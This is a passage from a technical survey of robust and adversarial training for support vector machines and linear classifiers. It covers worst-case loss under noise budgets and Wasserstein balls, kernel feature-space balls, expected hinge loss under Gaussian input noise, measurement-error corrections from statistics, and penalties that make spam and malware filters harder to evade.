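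For example, suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and ρ = 1, and that 10 of 100 examples have a score of 0.5 while the other 90 have a score of 3. With separate balls, the 10 low scores each fall by 1, which adds 10 to the total loss. The other scores fall to 2 and add nothing. A shared budget of 100 adds 100, because the opponent can use all of it on the examples with low scores.

The next table shows how much the total hinge loss can increase under each description of the noise, for the earlier set of 100 noisy examples with 100 features and σ = 0.1.

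| Description of the noise | Increase in total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| Budget at the 95% quantile of the total length | 101‖w‖ |
| Separate balls of radius 1 | up to 100‖w‖ |
| Separate balls of radius 1.64σ | up to 16‖w‖ |
| Gaussian noise, 95% quantile for a w fixed in advance | up to about 5‖w‖ |

The last row gives the least favourable case, where every score is exactly 1. The loss without noise is then zero, so noise can raise it but not lower it. On average, noise adds σ‖w‖/√(2π), or 0.04‖w‖, to the loss of each example.

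The budget is so far off because it allows all 100 perturbations to point directly against their own class along the same line. Independent noise vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so no single w can line up with all of them. If every example stays inside the margin, for instance, the total loss changes by −w·(sum of yΔ). That sum has a length of about σ√(100 × 100) = 10, so even a w chosen to suit the noise cannot raise the loss by much more than 10‖w‖.

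A budget has a slight advantage over balls that each contain its input's noise with 95% probability. Those balls must have a radius of 1.12 and can add up to 112‖w‖. The budget can be smaller because long and short perturbations partly average out in the total.

Xu and colleagues also use their theorem to explain why an ordinary SVM often outperforms the worst-case classifier when the noise is not adversarial. But if the Euclidean radii are equal, the two classifiers differ only in C, so tuning C would remove any difference in accuracy.

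### Test data as disturbed training data

The theorem also gives a new account of why SVMs predict well on data they have not seen. Xu and colleagues treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. They pair each test input with a training input that has the same label and is at most c away. The hinge loss of a paired test input exceeds that of its partner by at most c‖w‖, so

average test loss ≤ average training loss + c‖w‖ + a term for unpaired inputs

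As the data set grows, the share of unpaired inputs goes to zero. They use this to prove that SVMs with suitable kernels approach the lowest possible error rate if the penalty shrinks slowly enough. Unlike the usual proofs, theirs does not rely on a measure of how complex the set of available classifiers is.

However, the result concerns very large data sets. The proof divides the input space into cubes with sides of c/√d and requires enough data for training and test inputs to fall into them in matching numbers. For two features between 0 and 1, and c = 0.1, there are about 450 cells, counting each label separately. The bound on the chance that more than 10% of inputs are unpaired only becomes informative at around 250,000 examples. With ten features there are more than 10¹⁵ cells. The proof therefore cannot show that the penalty helps on small data sets for the same reason, though it may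 well do so.

### Wasserstein balls

Dividing the budget by m turns it into a limit on the average distance that inputs move. Wasserstein balls apply the same kind of limit to probability distributions. The training data define a distribution with weight 1/m on each example. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and another is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the training distribution contains every distribution within distance ρ of it.

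Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, train a classifier against the worst distribution in this ball. If inputs can take any value and labels cannot change, they find that

largest average hinge loss = ordinary average hinge loss + ρ‖w‖∗

With ρ = c/m, this is the same penalty as for the budget, but the formula also holds for separable data because the opponent can now split an example and move a small part of its weight very far.

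For the two inputs at 2 and −2 with w = 1, a budget of 0.5 could not cause any loss, but the matching Wasserstein radius of 0.25 can. The opponent can take a weight of 0.01 from the positive example and move it 25 units, which uses the whole radius because 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The score there falls from 2 to −23 and the hinge loss is 24, which adds 0.24 to the average. Moving a weight of 0.001 by 250 units adds 0.249. Moving ever smaller weights farther brings the increase arbitrarily close to ρ‖w‖ = 0.25, though it never reaches it.

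Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein loss is at least as large as the loss under the matching budget, and that the two are equal for non-separable data. The condition for equality fails for the logistic loss because its slope reaches its maximum only at infinitely low scores, but the Wasserstein formula still holds.

The formula therefore depends on rare, extreme outliers, almost the opposite of Gaussian noise spread over every input. If the features have natural limits, as pixel values do, such outliers are impossible and the formula overstates the worst case. The formula also assumes every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this untenable in most applications and offer a version in which the opponent can change labels for a fixed penalty.

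Choosing the radius again means choosing between covering the noise and protecting one boundary. If the ball must contain the true distribution with a given confidence, its radius shrinks like m^(−1/(d+1)) for m samples and d features, so with 100 features, halving it takes 2¹⁰¹ times as much data. A radius proportional to 1/√m halves with only four times as much data. The ball is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a proof that such radii are asymptotically optimal.

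The equivalence between robustness and a penalty on w has become a standard result, which appears in the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) under the name "regularization by robustification". *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) extends it to powers of the hinge loss. For the squared hinge loss, with a limit on the root-mean-square distance instead of the average, the worst case is

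(√(average squared hinge loss) + ρ‖w‖∗)²

*Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lets the user supply prior knowledge as a weight vector θ. The opponent can then move x only in ways that leave θ·x unchanged. With one such vector and Euclidean distances, the penalty becomes ρ times the distance from w to the nearest multiple of θ. A classifier agrees with the prior knowledge when its w is a multiple of θ, and it then has no penalty, whatever the length of w. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = (1, 0), the prior knowledge reduces the penalty from ρ to 0.8ρ.

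All these results depend on a loss that keeps growing as an input moves farther onto the wrong side. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) instead examines the share of misclassified inputs. An opponent maximises this share by using the allowance to push inputs that are close to the boundary just across it. If all 100 inputs are 1 unit from the boundary and the opponent can move them by 0.1 units on average, about 10 can be misclassified. The penalty is no longer a simple multiple of ‖w‖. According to work that the paper reviews, training amounts to minimising a regularised ramp loss, which is a hinge loss that stops growing beyond a certain point. This cap makes the problem non-convex.

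### Noise distributions chosen by an opponent

An opponent can choose the distribution of random noise instead of moving inputs to definite places. In *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM using Stochastic Adversaries*, Livni, Crammer and Globerson (2012) prove that training against such an opponent is equivalent to an SVM when there are two classes, and that this gives the regularisation constant a natural meaning. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the penalty is the length of the longest one, whereas the usual penalty combines all their lengths. In their tests, the new penalty was competitive with the usual one.

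A simple case shows how random noise can lead to an SVM. Let the opponent choose any noise distribution for each example, as long as its mean is zero and the average length of the perturbation is at most ρ. The most harmful noise lies along w, is almost always zero, and is very occasionally huge in one direction or the other. Half of the huge errors lower the score and raise the loss in proportion, while the other half raise the score and have almost no effect. The expected loss of each example therefore gets as close as one likes to

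ordinary hinge loss + ½ρ‖w‖

and the total penalty is ½mρ‖w‖. This is half the penalty from a budget of mρ, because zero-mean noise spends half its length in the harmless direction. As with Wasserstein balls, the data can be separable.

*Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2011), a master's thesis supervised by Globerson, restricts the opponent to Gaussian noise. The opponent chooses the noise covariance matrix Σ for each example, subject to a limit on its trace, the sum of the noise variances across features. Training minimises the expected hinge loss. The approach is attractive partly because the user may be able to estimate the noise variance from physical knowledge of the instrument. Ginodi reports that these classifiers perform as well as SVMs, and slightly better in some cases.

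For a given w, more variance in the score means a higher expected loss. The opponent therefore puts all the variance along w, which gives the score a standard deviation of √(trace) · ‖w‖.

With 100 features and σ = 0.1, the covariance of the real noise has a trace of 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the user enters this value, the opponent puts all the Gaussian noise in the worst direction, which gives the score a standard deviation of ‖w‖, ten times the true 0.1‖w‖. Entering a trace of σ² = 0.01 would match the real effect on the score.

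Some noise distributions increase the expected hinge loss more than Gaussian noise of the same power does. If an example has a score of 1 and the noise gives the score a standard deviation of v, Gaussian noise adds 0.40v to the expected loss, while noise equally likely to move the score up or down by exactly v adds 0.50v. This contradicts Ginodi's justification for considering only Gaussian noise, that the Gaussian is the most problematic noise distribution of bounded power because it has the highest entropy.

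### What a kernel does to the ball

Many SVMs separate classes nonlinearly in the original inputs by mapping each input x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, often with far more dimensions, and training a linear classifier there. The user never has to calculate φ(x), only the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), which is usually a simple formula. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2α²), where α is a width that the user chooses.

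The feature map φ generally turns a ball of input errors into a different shape. Take one input feature and φ(x) = (x, x²). An error of up to 0.5 around x = 1 becomes a piece of a parabola that reaches 1.35 units from φ(1) on one side but only 0.90 on the other. Around x = 3, the same error reaches 3.29 units, so the size of the noise also depends on the input.

For nonlinear classifiers, Bi and Zhang used a linear approximation. If the perturbation Δ is small, the classifier's output f changes by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of f at the recorded input. The gradient replaces the w of the linear case, so the best-case move is yρg/‖g‖. The approximation fails where the gradient is small compared with the curvature. For f(x) = x² − 2 and an input at 0, the gradient is zero, so the approximation predicts no change, but an error of 0.5 changes the output by 0.25.

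Xu and colleagues enclose the curved set in a ball in feature space instead. The squared distance between two mapped inputs is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

The lemma assumes that some increasing function of ‖x − x′‖² bounds the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), so a bounded input error can move φ(x) only within a ball in feature space. A classifier that is robust to every perturbation in that ball is therefore also robust to the original input errors.

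The condition excludes kernels that are not smooth. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input, however small, moves its image in feature space by √2, so robustness in that space is useless. The trained classifier gives every new input the same label.

The equivalence with the ordinary SVM can fail even for smooth kernels. A Gaussian kernel makes any set of distinct inputs separable in feature space, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the regularised loss may then be only an upper bound on the worst-case loss under a budget.

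In an appendix, they went further and stated a theorem for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs and decrease with it. According to the theorem, the largest value of w·φ over an input ball equals the largest value over a matching feature-space ball. For the Gaussian kernel, the radius of the second ball would be

√(2 − 2exp(−ρ²/2α²))

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, disproved this with a short counterexample. Under a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1. If w = φ(x), then w·φ(x) = 1, and no other input can give a larger value. But the feature-space ball also contains longer vectors, which no input maps to. With ρ = α, its radius is 0.89 and the largest value over it is 1.89. The proof had assumed that mapped inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space, but under this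 kernel they all lie on a sphere. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out that the 2009 paper's other results do not use this theorem and are unaffected.

The feature-space ball can be very pessimistic for a worst-case classifier, which needs the lowest value of w·φ. In the same example, w·φ falls from 1 to 0.61 over the real input errors, but to 0.11 over the ball.

Later work calculates the radius for particular kernels. Maggioni and Spinelli (2023), in *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, obtain the radius above for the Gaussian kernel, this time only as a bound. For the polynomial kernel (x·x′)^p, their formula simplifies to

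(‖x‖ + ρ)^p − ‖x‖^p

With p = 2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 1.25 for an input of length 1 and 3.25 for an input of length 3, so inputs far from the origin need much larger balls. If the input errors are bounded in the maximum norm, ρ has to be multiplied by √d in both formulas to reach the corners of the cube.

Maggioni and Spinelli's final training problem is more conservative than the exact robust problem, although they describe the two as equivalent. It replaces the curved set with a ball. A kernel classifier's w is a weighted sum of mapped training inputs, and the problem also replaces the length of w with a larger quantity, the sum of the lengths of those weighted terms. If 100 terms each have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, w has a length of about 10, but the sum is 100. These replacements allow the problem to be a linear program for some choices of penalty.

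Couellan and Jan approximate the unknown φ with random Fourier features. For a Gaussian kernel, they draw random vectors ω and use cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) as features. Each pair places the input on a circle, and an error Δ rotates it by the angle ω·Δ, which is at most ρ‖ω‖ when Δ lies in a Euclidean ball of radius ρ. This gives an explicit limit on the error in the new features. Training then becomes a linear worst-case problem, which stochastic gradient methods can solve for data sets too large for an SOCP solver. The limit applies to the approximate features, so the protection depends on how well they match the kernel.

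## Classifiers that keep the Gaussian and average the loss

Most of the methods so far bound the uncertainty with a ball, an ellipsoid or a budget, even when they start from a Gaussian. One can also keep the Gaussian and minimise the expected loss under it. *Linear Maximum Margin Classifier for Learning from Uncertain Data* (Tzelepis, Mezaris and Patras, 2015) does this for the support vector machine. The user supplies a covariance matrix for each training example, and the classifier minimises the usual penalty on w plus the average expected hinge loss.

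### The expected hinge loss

Write u = 1 − score for an example's deficit, and s for the standard deviation that the noise gives its score. With equal noise in every direction s = σ‖w‖, and in general s = √(wᵀΣw). The noisy deficit is then u + sZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian. The hinge loss is positive only when Z is above −u/s, so its average is

∫ (u + sz) φ(z) dz, for z from −u/s to infinity

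Here φ is the normal density, and Φ will stand for its distribution function. The u part of the integral is u times the probability that Z exceeds −u/s, which is Φ(u/s). For the other part, note that −φ(z) has derivative zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) is φ(u/s). Together:

expected hinge loss = uΦ(u/s) + sφ(u/s)

Tzelepis and colleagues get the same result by rotating and rescaling a d-dimensional integral until only one variable matters. The formula also appears in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), where the weights are Gaussian instead of the inputs. The algebra is the same because w·x is Gaussian either way.

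In the running example, the input (1, 1) has a score of 1.4, so u = −0.4. With σ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1, the expected loss is −0.4 × 0.212 + 0.5 × 0.290, or about 0.06. The worst-case loss over a ball with ρ = 0.5 is 0.10.

The expected loss is convex in w and b, like the worst-case loss. It rises with u at the rate Φ(u/s), the probability that the noisy input has a positive hinge loss, and with s at the rate φ(u/s). If w gets longer while the score stays fixed, the expected loss therefore rises by σφ(u/s) per unit of length, while the worst-case loss rises by ρ for any example where it is positive. The next table compares the two for ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = ρ = 0.5.

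| Deficit u | Ordinary hinge loss | Average over the Gaussian | Worst case in the ball | Pull on ‖w‖, average | Pull on ‖w‖, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.004 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.000 | 2.50 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

For a badly misclassified point, input errors that raise the loss cancel those that lower it, so the average loss is almost exactly u, whereas the worst-case loss is u + ρ‖w‖. An outlier pulls the boundary towards itself equally hard under both losses, but it also shortens w only under the worst-case loss.

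No fixed multiple of σ can serve as the radius that makes the worst-case loss equal the average loss. The radius would have to be 0.92σ at u = −0.4, 0.40σ at u = 0 and 0.08σ at u = 0.5. The average loss also lies above the ordinary hinge, while maximising over the true inputs gives a smoothed hinge that lies below it.

Giving every point the same Euclidean radius only changes C, but giving every point the same σ can change the boundary itself. When the length of w is capped, the expected loss under this noise is a hinge with a rounded corner, and rescaling w cannot turn it into an ordinary hinge.

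### Very noisy examples

An unreliable example still affects the boundary under averaging, whereas the best-case classifier ignores it. When s is much larger than u, Φ(u/s) is close to one half, so the example keeps about half its influence on the boundary. It also adds about 0.40σ‖w‖ to the loss, which favours a shorter w.

The effect is still milder than in the worst case. In the earlier set of 100 examples with class means 3 units apart, one ball of radius 150 made the worst-case classifier collapse. Replacing that ball with a Gaussian of σ = 150 adds at most 60‖w‖ to the total loss, while lengthening w from zero lowers the total hinge loss by 150‖w‖. When the classes are the same size and have different means, no σ can shrink w to zero. As w shrinks, s shrinks too, and every deficit ends up many standard deviations from the corner of the hinge, so the noise averages out.

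### Training with the formula or with samples

One could approximate the expected loss by training an ordinary SVM on many noisy copies of each input. Tzelepis and colleagues tried this on toy data and needed 1,000 copies of each input in two dimensions, and 50,000 in three, to come within about 1.7 degrees of the boundary that the formula gives.

They conclude that sampling becomes impractical in high dimensions, but the inequality they cite for the sampling error does not contain the number of samples, so it cannot be used to work out how many are needed. For a fixed w, the dimension does not matter, because the average over N copies has a standard error of at most s/√N, which is 0.016 for s = 0.5 and N = 1,000. The difficulty comes from fitting w to the same samples, since with more features w can fit more of their random variation.

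With the formula, each training step takes little more computation than for an ordinary SVM. If Σ is diagonal, the extra work is one more sum over the features. Tzelepis and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and moves w and b in the direction that lowers the batch's loss.

They also offer a version that keeps only the directions containing most of an example's noise. Their definition projects the recorded input onto those directions too, so it changes the training data as well as the noise model.

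### Experiments on five data sets

Tzelepis and colleagues compared their classifier with an ordinary SVM, a version of their own method that uses round Gaussians, and Power SVM. By their description, Power SVM is a best-case method that surrounds each example with a ball and assigns zero loss if any point of the ball is on the correct side. Its comparison with the round-Gaussian version is the closest the paper comes to testing balls against Gaussians.

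The digit test used handwritten 1s and 7s, with 25 training images of each, about 2,000 test images and 100 runs. The researchers rotated the images by up to 15 degrees and shifted them by up to 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 pixels in each direction. To calculate the covariance, they assumed Gaussian shifts with a standard deviation of 5/3 pixels and used the image's gradients to approximate how each pixel would change.

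The other data sets came with some measure of spread:

- The breast cancer data have 569 records, each summarising measurements of many cell nuclei.
- The EEG data come from 32 people who each watched 40 music videos. The task is to predict their ratings, and the variances come from splitting each recording into time windows.
- The video data have 20 kinds of event to detect in about 24,000 test videos, with means and variances taken over the frames of each video.

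The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in every row except the last. The last row gives mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right videos ahead of the others.

| Test | Ordinary SVM | Power SVM | Round Gaussians | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no distortion | 99.52 | 99.63 | 99.68 | 99.71 |
| Digits, shifts up to 5 pixels | 82.40 | 81.57 | 81.33 | 83.10 |
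| Digits, shifts up to 11 pixels | 60.27 | 62.59 | 63.28 | 63.53 |
| Breast cancer | 95.15 | 96.37 | 96.53 | 97.14 |
| EEG, arousal rating | 62.6 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 65.9 |
| Video events | 14.78 | 15.13 | 17.46 | 18.06 |

The round Gaussians beat Power SVM in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting the digit, EEG and video tests left out of the table. This is modest evidence for averaging. The digit experiment distorts test images as well as training images, which does not suit a best-case method. Tzelepis and colleagues do not say how they set Power SVM's balls, and they did not test a worst-case classifier.

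Giving the noise a direction helped a little more. On the distorted digits, the full method was between 0.06 percentage points worse and 1.8 points better than round Gaussians. The projected version beat the full method by up to 3.3 points, but the researchers report it at whichever share of the variance gave the best result, which makes it look better. The breast cancer result comes from ten random test sets of about 57 records, so the gain over round Gaussians is about one more correctly classified record in every three test sets.

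The variances are also not always measurement error. For the breast cancer data, the researchers rescaled them to fit the range of the features. In the video data, the variance measures how much the content of a video changes, which may help identify the event. Adding the variances to the ordinary SVM as extra features raised its score from 14.78 to 21.77, a much larger gain than modelling them as noise. Using the variances both ways gave 24.42.

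The largest reported improvements come from the fifth test, detecting advertisements on four news channels, but its baseline looks faulty. The ordinary SVM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is the same to four decimals whichever channel it was trained on. A classifier that labelled every clip an advertisement would produce this pattern.

### Squared loss and noise injection

The average is simpler still for the squared loss. Let r = w·x + b − y be the residual. Noise with mean zero changes it to r + w·Δ, and the average of (r + w·Δ)² is

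r² + σ²‖w‖²

The cross term 2r(w·Δ) averages to zero, and the noise need not be Gaussian. The penalty over m examples is mσ²‖w‖², which ridge regression also adds to keep w short. The result also applies to classification, because (1 − score)² equals r² when y is +1 or −1.

In the worst case, the error moves the prediction further away from y, and the loss is

(|r| + ρ‖w‖)² = r² + 2ρ|r|‖w‖ + ρ²‖w‖²

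For r = 0, the worst-case loss equals the average loss exactly when ρ = σ, so the radius is one standard deviation. With that radius, the middle term, 2ρ|r|‖w‖, raises the worst-case loss further above the average as the residual grows. With ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = ρ = 0.5, a residual of 2 gives an average loss of 4.25 and a worst-case loss of 6.25. The bound therefore makes squared loss, which is already sensitive to outliers, even more sensitive to them.

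*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extends the averaging result to neural networks. People often add random noise to a network's inputs during training to stop it from fitting individual examples too closely. Bishop expands the network's output as a Taylor series and shows that adding small noise has the same effect as adding a penalty to the squared error, equal to σ² times the average squared gradient of the output. For a linear function the gradient is w, so the penalty is again σ²‖w‖².

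The expansion also produces a second-derivative term that can be arbitrarily negative. Bishop removes it by arguing that it vanishes at the minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to match the average target at every input. A linear function's second derivatives are zero, so here the result is exact for noise of any size.

Logistic loss behaves similarly. If p is the probability the classifier gives to either label, Bishop's formula implies that noise adds about ½σ²p(1 − p)‖w‖². This penalty is largest at the decision boundary and shrinks with distance from it. For the running example, it raises the loss from 0.22 to about 0.24. In both cases, halving σ cuts the penalty to a quarter. At the corner of the hinge, where the slope changes abruptly, the noise adds 0.40σ‖w‖, so halving σ only halves the penalty.

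### Undoing noise that is already in the training inputs

Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise prepares a classifier for noise in later inputs. But it makes the classifier worse if the training inputs are already noisy and the later inputs will be clean.

In linear regression with one feature, adding the penalty for Gaussian noise makes the fitted slope less accurate if the recorded inputs are already noisy. Suppose the true inputs have variance 1 and the noise has σ = 0.5. The noise spreads out the recorded inputs without changing y, so the fitted slope is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times the true slope. Adding the penalty σ²‖w‖² counts the noise a second time and reduces this factor to 1/1.5, or 0.67. The squared residual on the recorded inputs is already too large by σ²‖w‖² on average, so the right correction is to subtract that amount, which brings the factor to 1/(1.25 − 0.25) = 1.

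The sign of the correction thus depends on where the noise is, as it did for the norm balls. Subtracting the correction also has a similar drawback: according to *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Measurement Error Models* (2020), the corrected loss can stop being convex when there are more features than examples.

In *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression* (1985), Stefanski and Carroll developed corrections after researchers on the Framingham Heart Study asked about errors in their risk factors. In one group of men, about a quarter of the variation in blood pressure readings was within the same person. Ignoring this variation generally makes predicted risk too low for high-risk people and too high for low-risk people.

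One of their corrections replaces each recorded input by

c = x + ½σ²yw

The moved input c comes from the product of the logistic probability of y and the Gaussian density of x, both given the true input x′. The factors that involve both the data and x′ combine into exp(x′·c/σ²), so c contains everything the data can reveal about x′. Given c, the probability of the label y is 1/(1 + e^(−y(w·c + b))), which doesn't depend on x′. An ordinary logistic regression on the moved inputs is therefore correct, whatever the true inputs are.

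This is almost Bi and Zhang's method. Each input moves along w towards its own class by ½σ²‖w‖, which is 0.125 when σ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1. The same formula gave the ball radius that matched the Gaussian penalty for large deficits. If Bi and Zhang's alternating algorithm used the logistic loss without a penalty on w, and reset every radius to ½σ²‖w‖ after each fit, any w it converged to would solve Stefanski and Carroll's equation. That equation can have several solutions, some of them wrong, so Stefanski and Carroll fit an ordinary logistic regression first, move the inputs once and fit again.

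### Estimating every true input

The 2004 derivation instead maximised over every true input together with w and b. Statisticians had already studied this procedure, called functional maximum likelihood, for logistic regression with Gaussian noise.

A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the data grow. Functional maximum likelihood is consistent for linear regression with known noise variance. Carroll (1983) proved in *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Logistic Errors-in-Variables Regression Models* that for logistic regression the method cannot, in general, be both consistent and asymptotically normal, even when σ is known. The usual theory fails because every new example adds a new unknown. Taking more and more repeat measurements of each input restores consistency, but adding more examples does not.

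Functional maximum likelihood maximises over x′, which moves each input by σ²(1 − p)yw, where p is the probability of the input's own label at the new position. The correct move is σ²yw/2, so the method moves misclassified inputs too far and well-classified inputs too little. Stefanski shows in *Correcting Data for Measurement Error in Generalized Linear Models* that this leaves an error proportional to σ² when the noise is small.

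For example, take a single feature with true inputs at 1 and −1, a true slope of 1, b = 0 and σ = 0.5. To first order in σ², ignoring the noise gives an estimated slope of 0.81, maximising over the true inputs gives 1.06, and the correct move gives 1.00.

Carroll also ran a small simulation with 100 data sets at each sample size. With 200 examples per data set, functional maximum likelihood was less accurate than ignoring the noise on all four quantities measured. With 400, it was more accurate on two of the four. Carroll judged neither method acceptable.

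The proof applies to the logistic model Bi and Zhang started from, not to the hinge loss and norm-bounded uncertainty they ended with. The damage to a classifier may also be limited, since multiplying w and b by the same factor doesn't move the boundary. But with several features, the error in w need not be parallel to w, and when it isn't, it rotates the boundary.

Integrating over the true inputs avoids the problem but requires knowing their distribution. Regression calibration uses the same knowledge more simply, by replacing each recorded input with the expected true input given the recorded one. If the true inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and σ = 0.5, this moves every input a fifth of the way to the mean. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) reports that, in logistic regression, regression calibration does better than corrections like Stefanski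 and Carroll's when the association and the noise are moderate and positive cases are rare.

Another method, SIMEX, adds extra noise at several levels, records how the estimates change and extrapolates back to no noise. In the linear example, extra noise with zero, one and two times the original variance gives factors of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.57. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.97 at zero total noise, close to the correct value of 1.

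*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared such corrections on 1,500 simulated medical data sets with a single noisy input. The teams applying the methods did not know the true relationships while they developed their code. They expected Bayesian methods, which average over the true inputs, to do better than regression calibration, and SIMEX to come last. Instead SIMEX was the most accurate. With the same type of flexible curve, the typical squared error (times 1,000) was 4.9 for SIMEX, 11.4 for regression calibration and at least 14.2 for the Bayesian methods. When the true relationship was linear, the errors for SIMEX and regression calibration were nearly equal, at 1.2 and 1.4. These results support Bi and Zhang's caution that averaging over the true inputs, though principled, may not be the best choice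 in practice.

### When σ or the tails are wrong

If σ is right, averaging the loss over the Gaussian gives each example's expected loss under the real noise, and the corrections above can be used. We can estimate σ from repeat measurements even when the true inputs are unknown, because the difference between two independent readings has variance 2σ².

A wrong σ does limited harm when the method adds noise. At u = 0, entering twice the true σ doubles the expected hinge loss. An overestimate is much more dangerous when the method subtracts noise. In the linear example, entering σ = 1 instead of 0.5 makes the slope 1/(1.25 − 1), which is four times its true value, and above σ = 1.12 the corrected loss has no minimum. Entering 0.25 gives 0.84 of the true slope, which is still better than no correction.

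The shape of the noise matters less near the margin than far from it. Suppose 10% of the errors have five times the standard deviation of the rest, and the overall standard deviation of the score is s. At u = 0 the expected hinge loss is 0.30s, compared with 0.40s for a Gaussian. At u = −4s it is 0.0084s, more than a thousand times the Gaussian value. Training with the Gaussian formula wrongly treats such an example as safe, but the missed loss is small unless nearly all the examples are that far from the margin.

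How much the shape of the noise distribution matters to a correction depends on the loss. A correction for squared loss needs only the noise covariance. Woolsey and Huang (2025), in *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error*, note that several standard corrections, including SIMEX, were first built for Gaussian errors, although skewed and heavy-tailed errors are common in finance and environmental science. Their method also uses the third and fourth moments of the noise, which measure its skew and the weight of its tails.

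The shape of the noise matters less when the errors are small. Stefanski derives the move of ½σ²yw again, using only the variance, and shows that it removes the bias of order σ² whatever the shape of the noise. Stefanski and Carroll also tested their corrections in simulations with 300 and 600 examples, using the mixture above, in which one error in ten has five times the usual standard deviation. The corrections still performed well. They advised against correcting in most small samples, where the extra variability outweighs the reduction in bias.

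## Adversarial training of linear classifiers

Errors from instruments, estimates and missing values are unintentional, but a spammer who rewords an email to get past a filter picks the change that works best, so no σ describes the resulting errors. The radius ρ now stands for the largest change the opponent can make, or the largest one that leaves the input's real class unchanged. Adversarial training is the same worst-case method, applied where it fits well because the training inputs are accurate and later ones are altered. Research on this threat often uses the logistic loss and maximum-norm balls.

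### The adversarial logistic loss

The logistic loss falls as the score rises, so the opponent wants the lowest score in the ball. If no feature can change by more than ρ, the dual norm gives that score as the recorded one minus ρ‖w‖₁. Therefore

largest logistic loss over the ball = ln(1 + exp(−score + ρ‖w‖₁))

Feng and Paudice (2026) train with this loss in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) take the same step for any decreasing loss and a family of norms in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*. In the running example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and ρ = 0.5, the score falls from 1.4 to 0.7 and the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.40.

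Finding the worst point is hard for neural networks. A common shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, moves each feature by ρ in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. This shortcut is exact for a linear classifier because the gradient is always parallel to w.

When ρ‖w‖₁ is inside the loss, each example shrinks the weights with strength ρq, where q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label at the worst point in the example's ball. In the running example q is 0.33, and it falls towards zero as the example's worst-case margin grows. A penalty on ‖w‖₁ outside the loss would instead shrink the weights with the same strength throughout training. If some linear boundary leaves every ball on its correct side, the loss can fall towards zero as w grows, and ρ then affects only the direction of w.

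A large radius ρ can still make the classifier collapse to w = 0, where every q is ½. Giving feature j a small weight lowers the average loss in proportion to half the distance between the class means for that feature, and raises it in proportion to ρ. So with classes of equal size, w = 0 is the solution when no feature has class means more than 2ρ apart.

### Sparse or evenly spread weights

Which kind of w is safe depends on the norm that bounds the opponent's perturbation. The table shows how far an opponent can lower the scores of two classifiers, each with 100 features and ‖w‖ = 1. One gives every feature a weight of magnitude 0.1, and the other puts a weight of 1 on a single feature.

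| What the opponent can do | Evenly spread weights | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Change every feature by up to 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Change the features by a total of 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Make a change of Euclidean length 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the opponent can change every feature a little, each feature the classifier uses adds to the harm they can do, so the loss favours sparse weights. When the opponent can change a few features a lot, they change those with the largest weights, so the loss favours weights of equal size.

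People who build spam filters had already recommended evenly distributed weights as a rule of thumb. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used the equivalence between robustness and regularisation to work out when the rule is right. Spammers want to change as few words as possible, which corresponds to bounding their changes in the sum norm. The matching penalty is the largest absolute weight, which favours evenly distributed weights. But such weights use every feature, while sparse weights are faster and take less memory on a phone. As a compromise, they proposed an "octagonal" penalty, a weighted average of ‖w‖₁ and the largest absolute weight.

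One experiment compared five SVMs with different penalties on two real tasks: filtering spam, using the presence or absence of 200 words, and detecting malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. Each task used a sample of 500 legitimate and 500 malicious items, half of them for training. An opponent who knew the classifier then altered the malicious test items. The procedure was repeated five times. The SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the opponent changed more features. The SVM with the octagonal penalty was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights.

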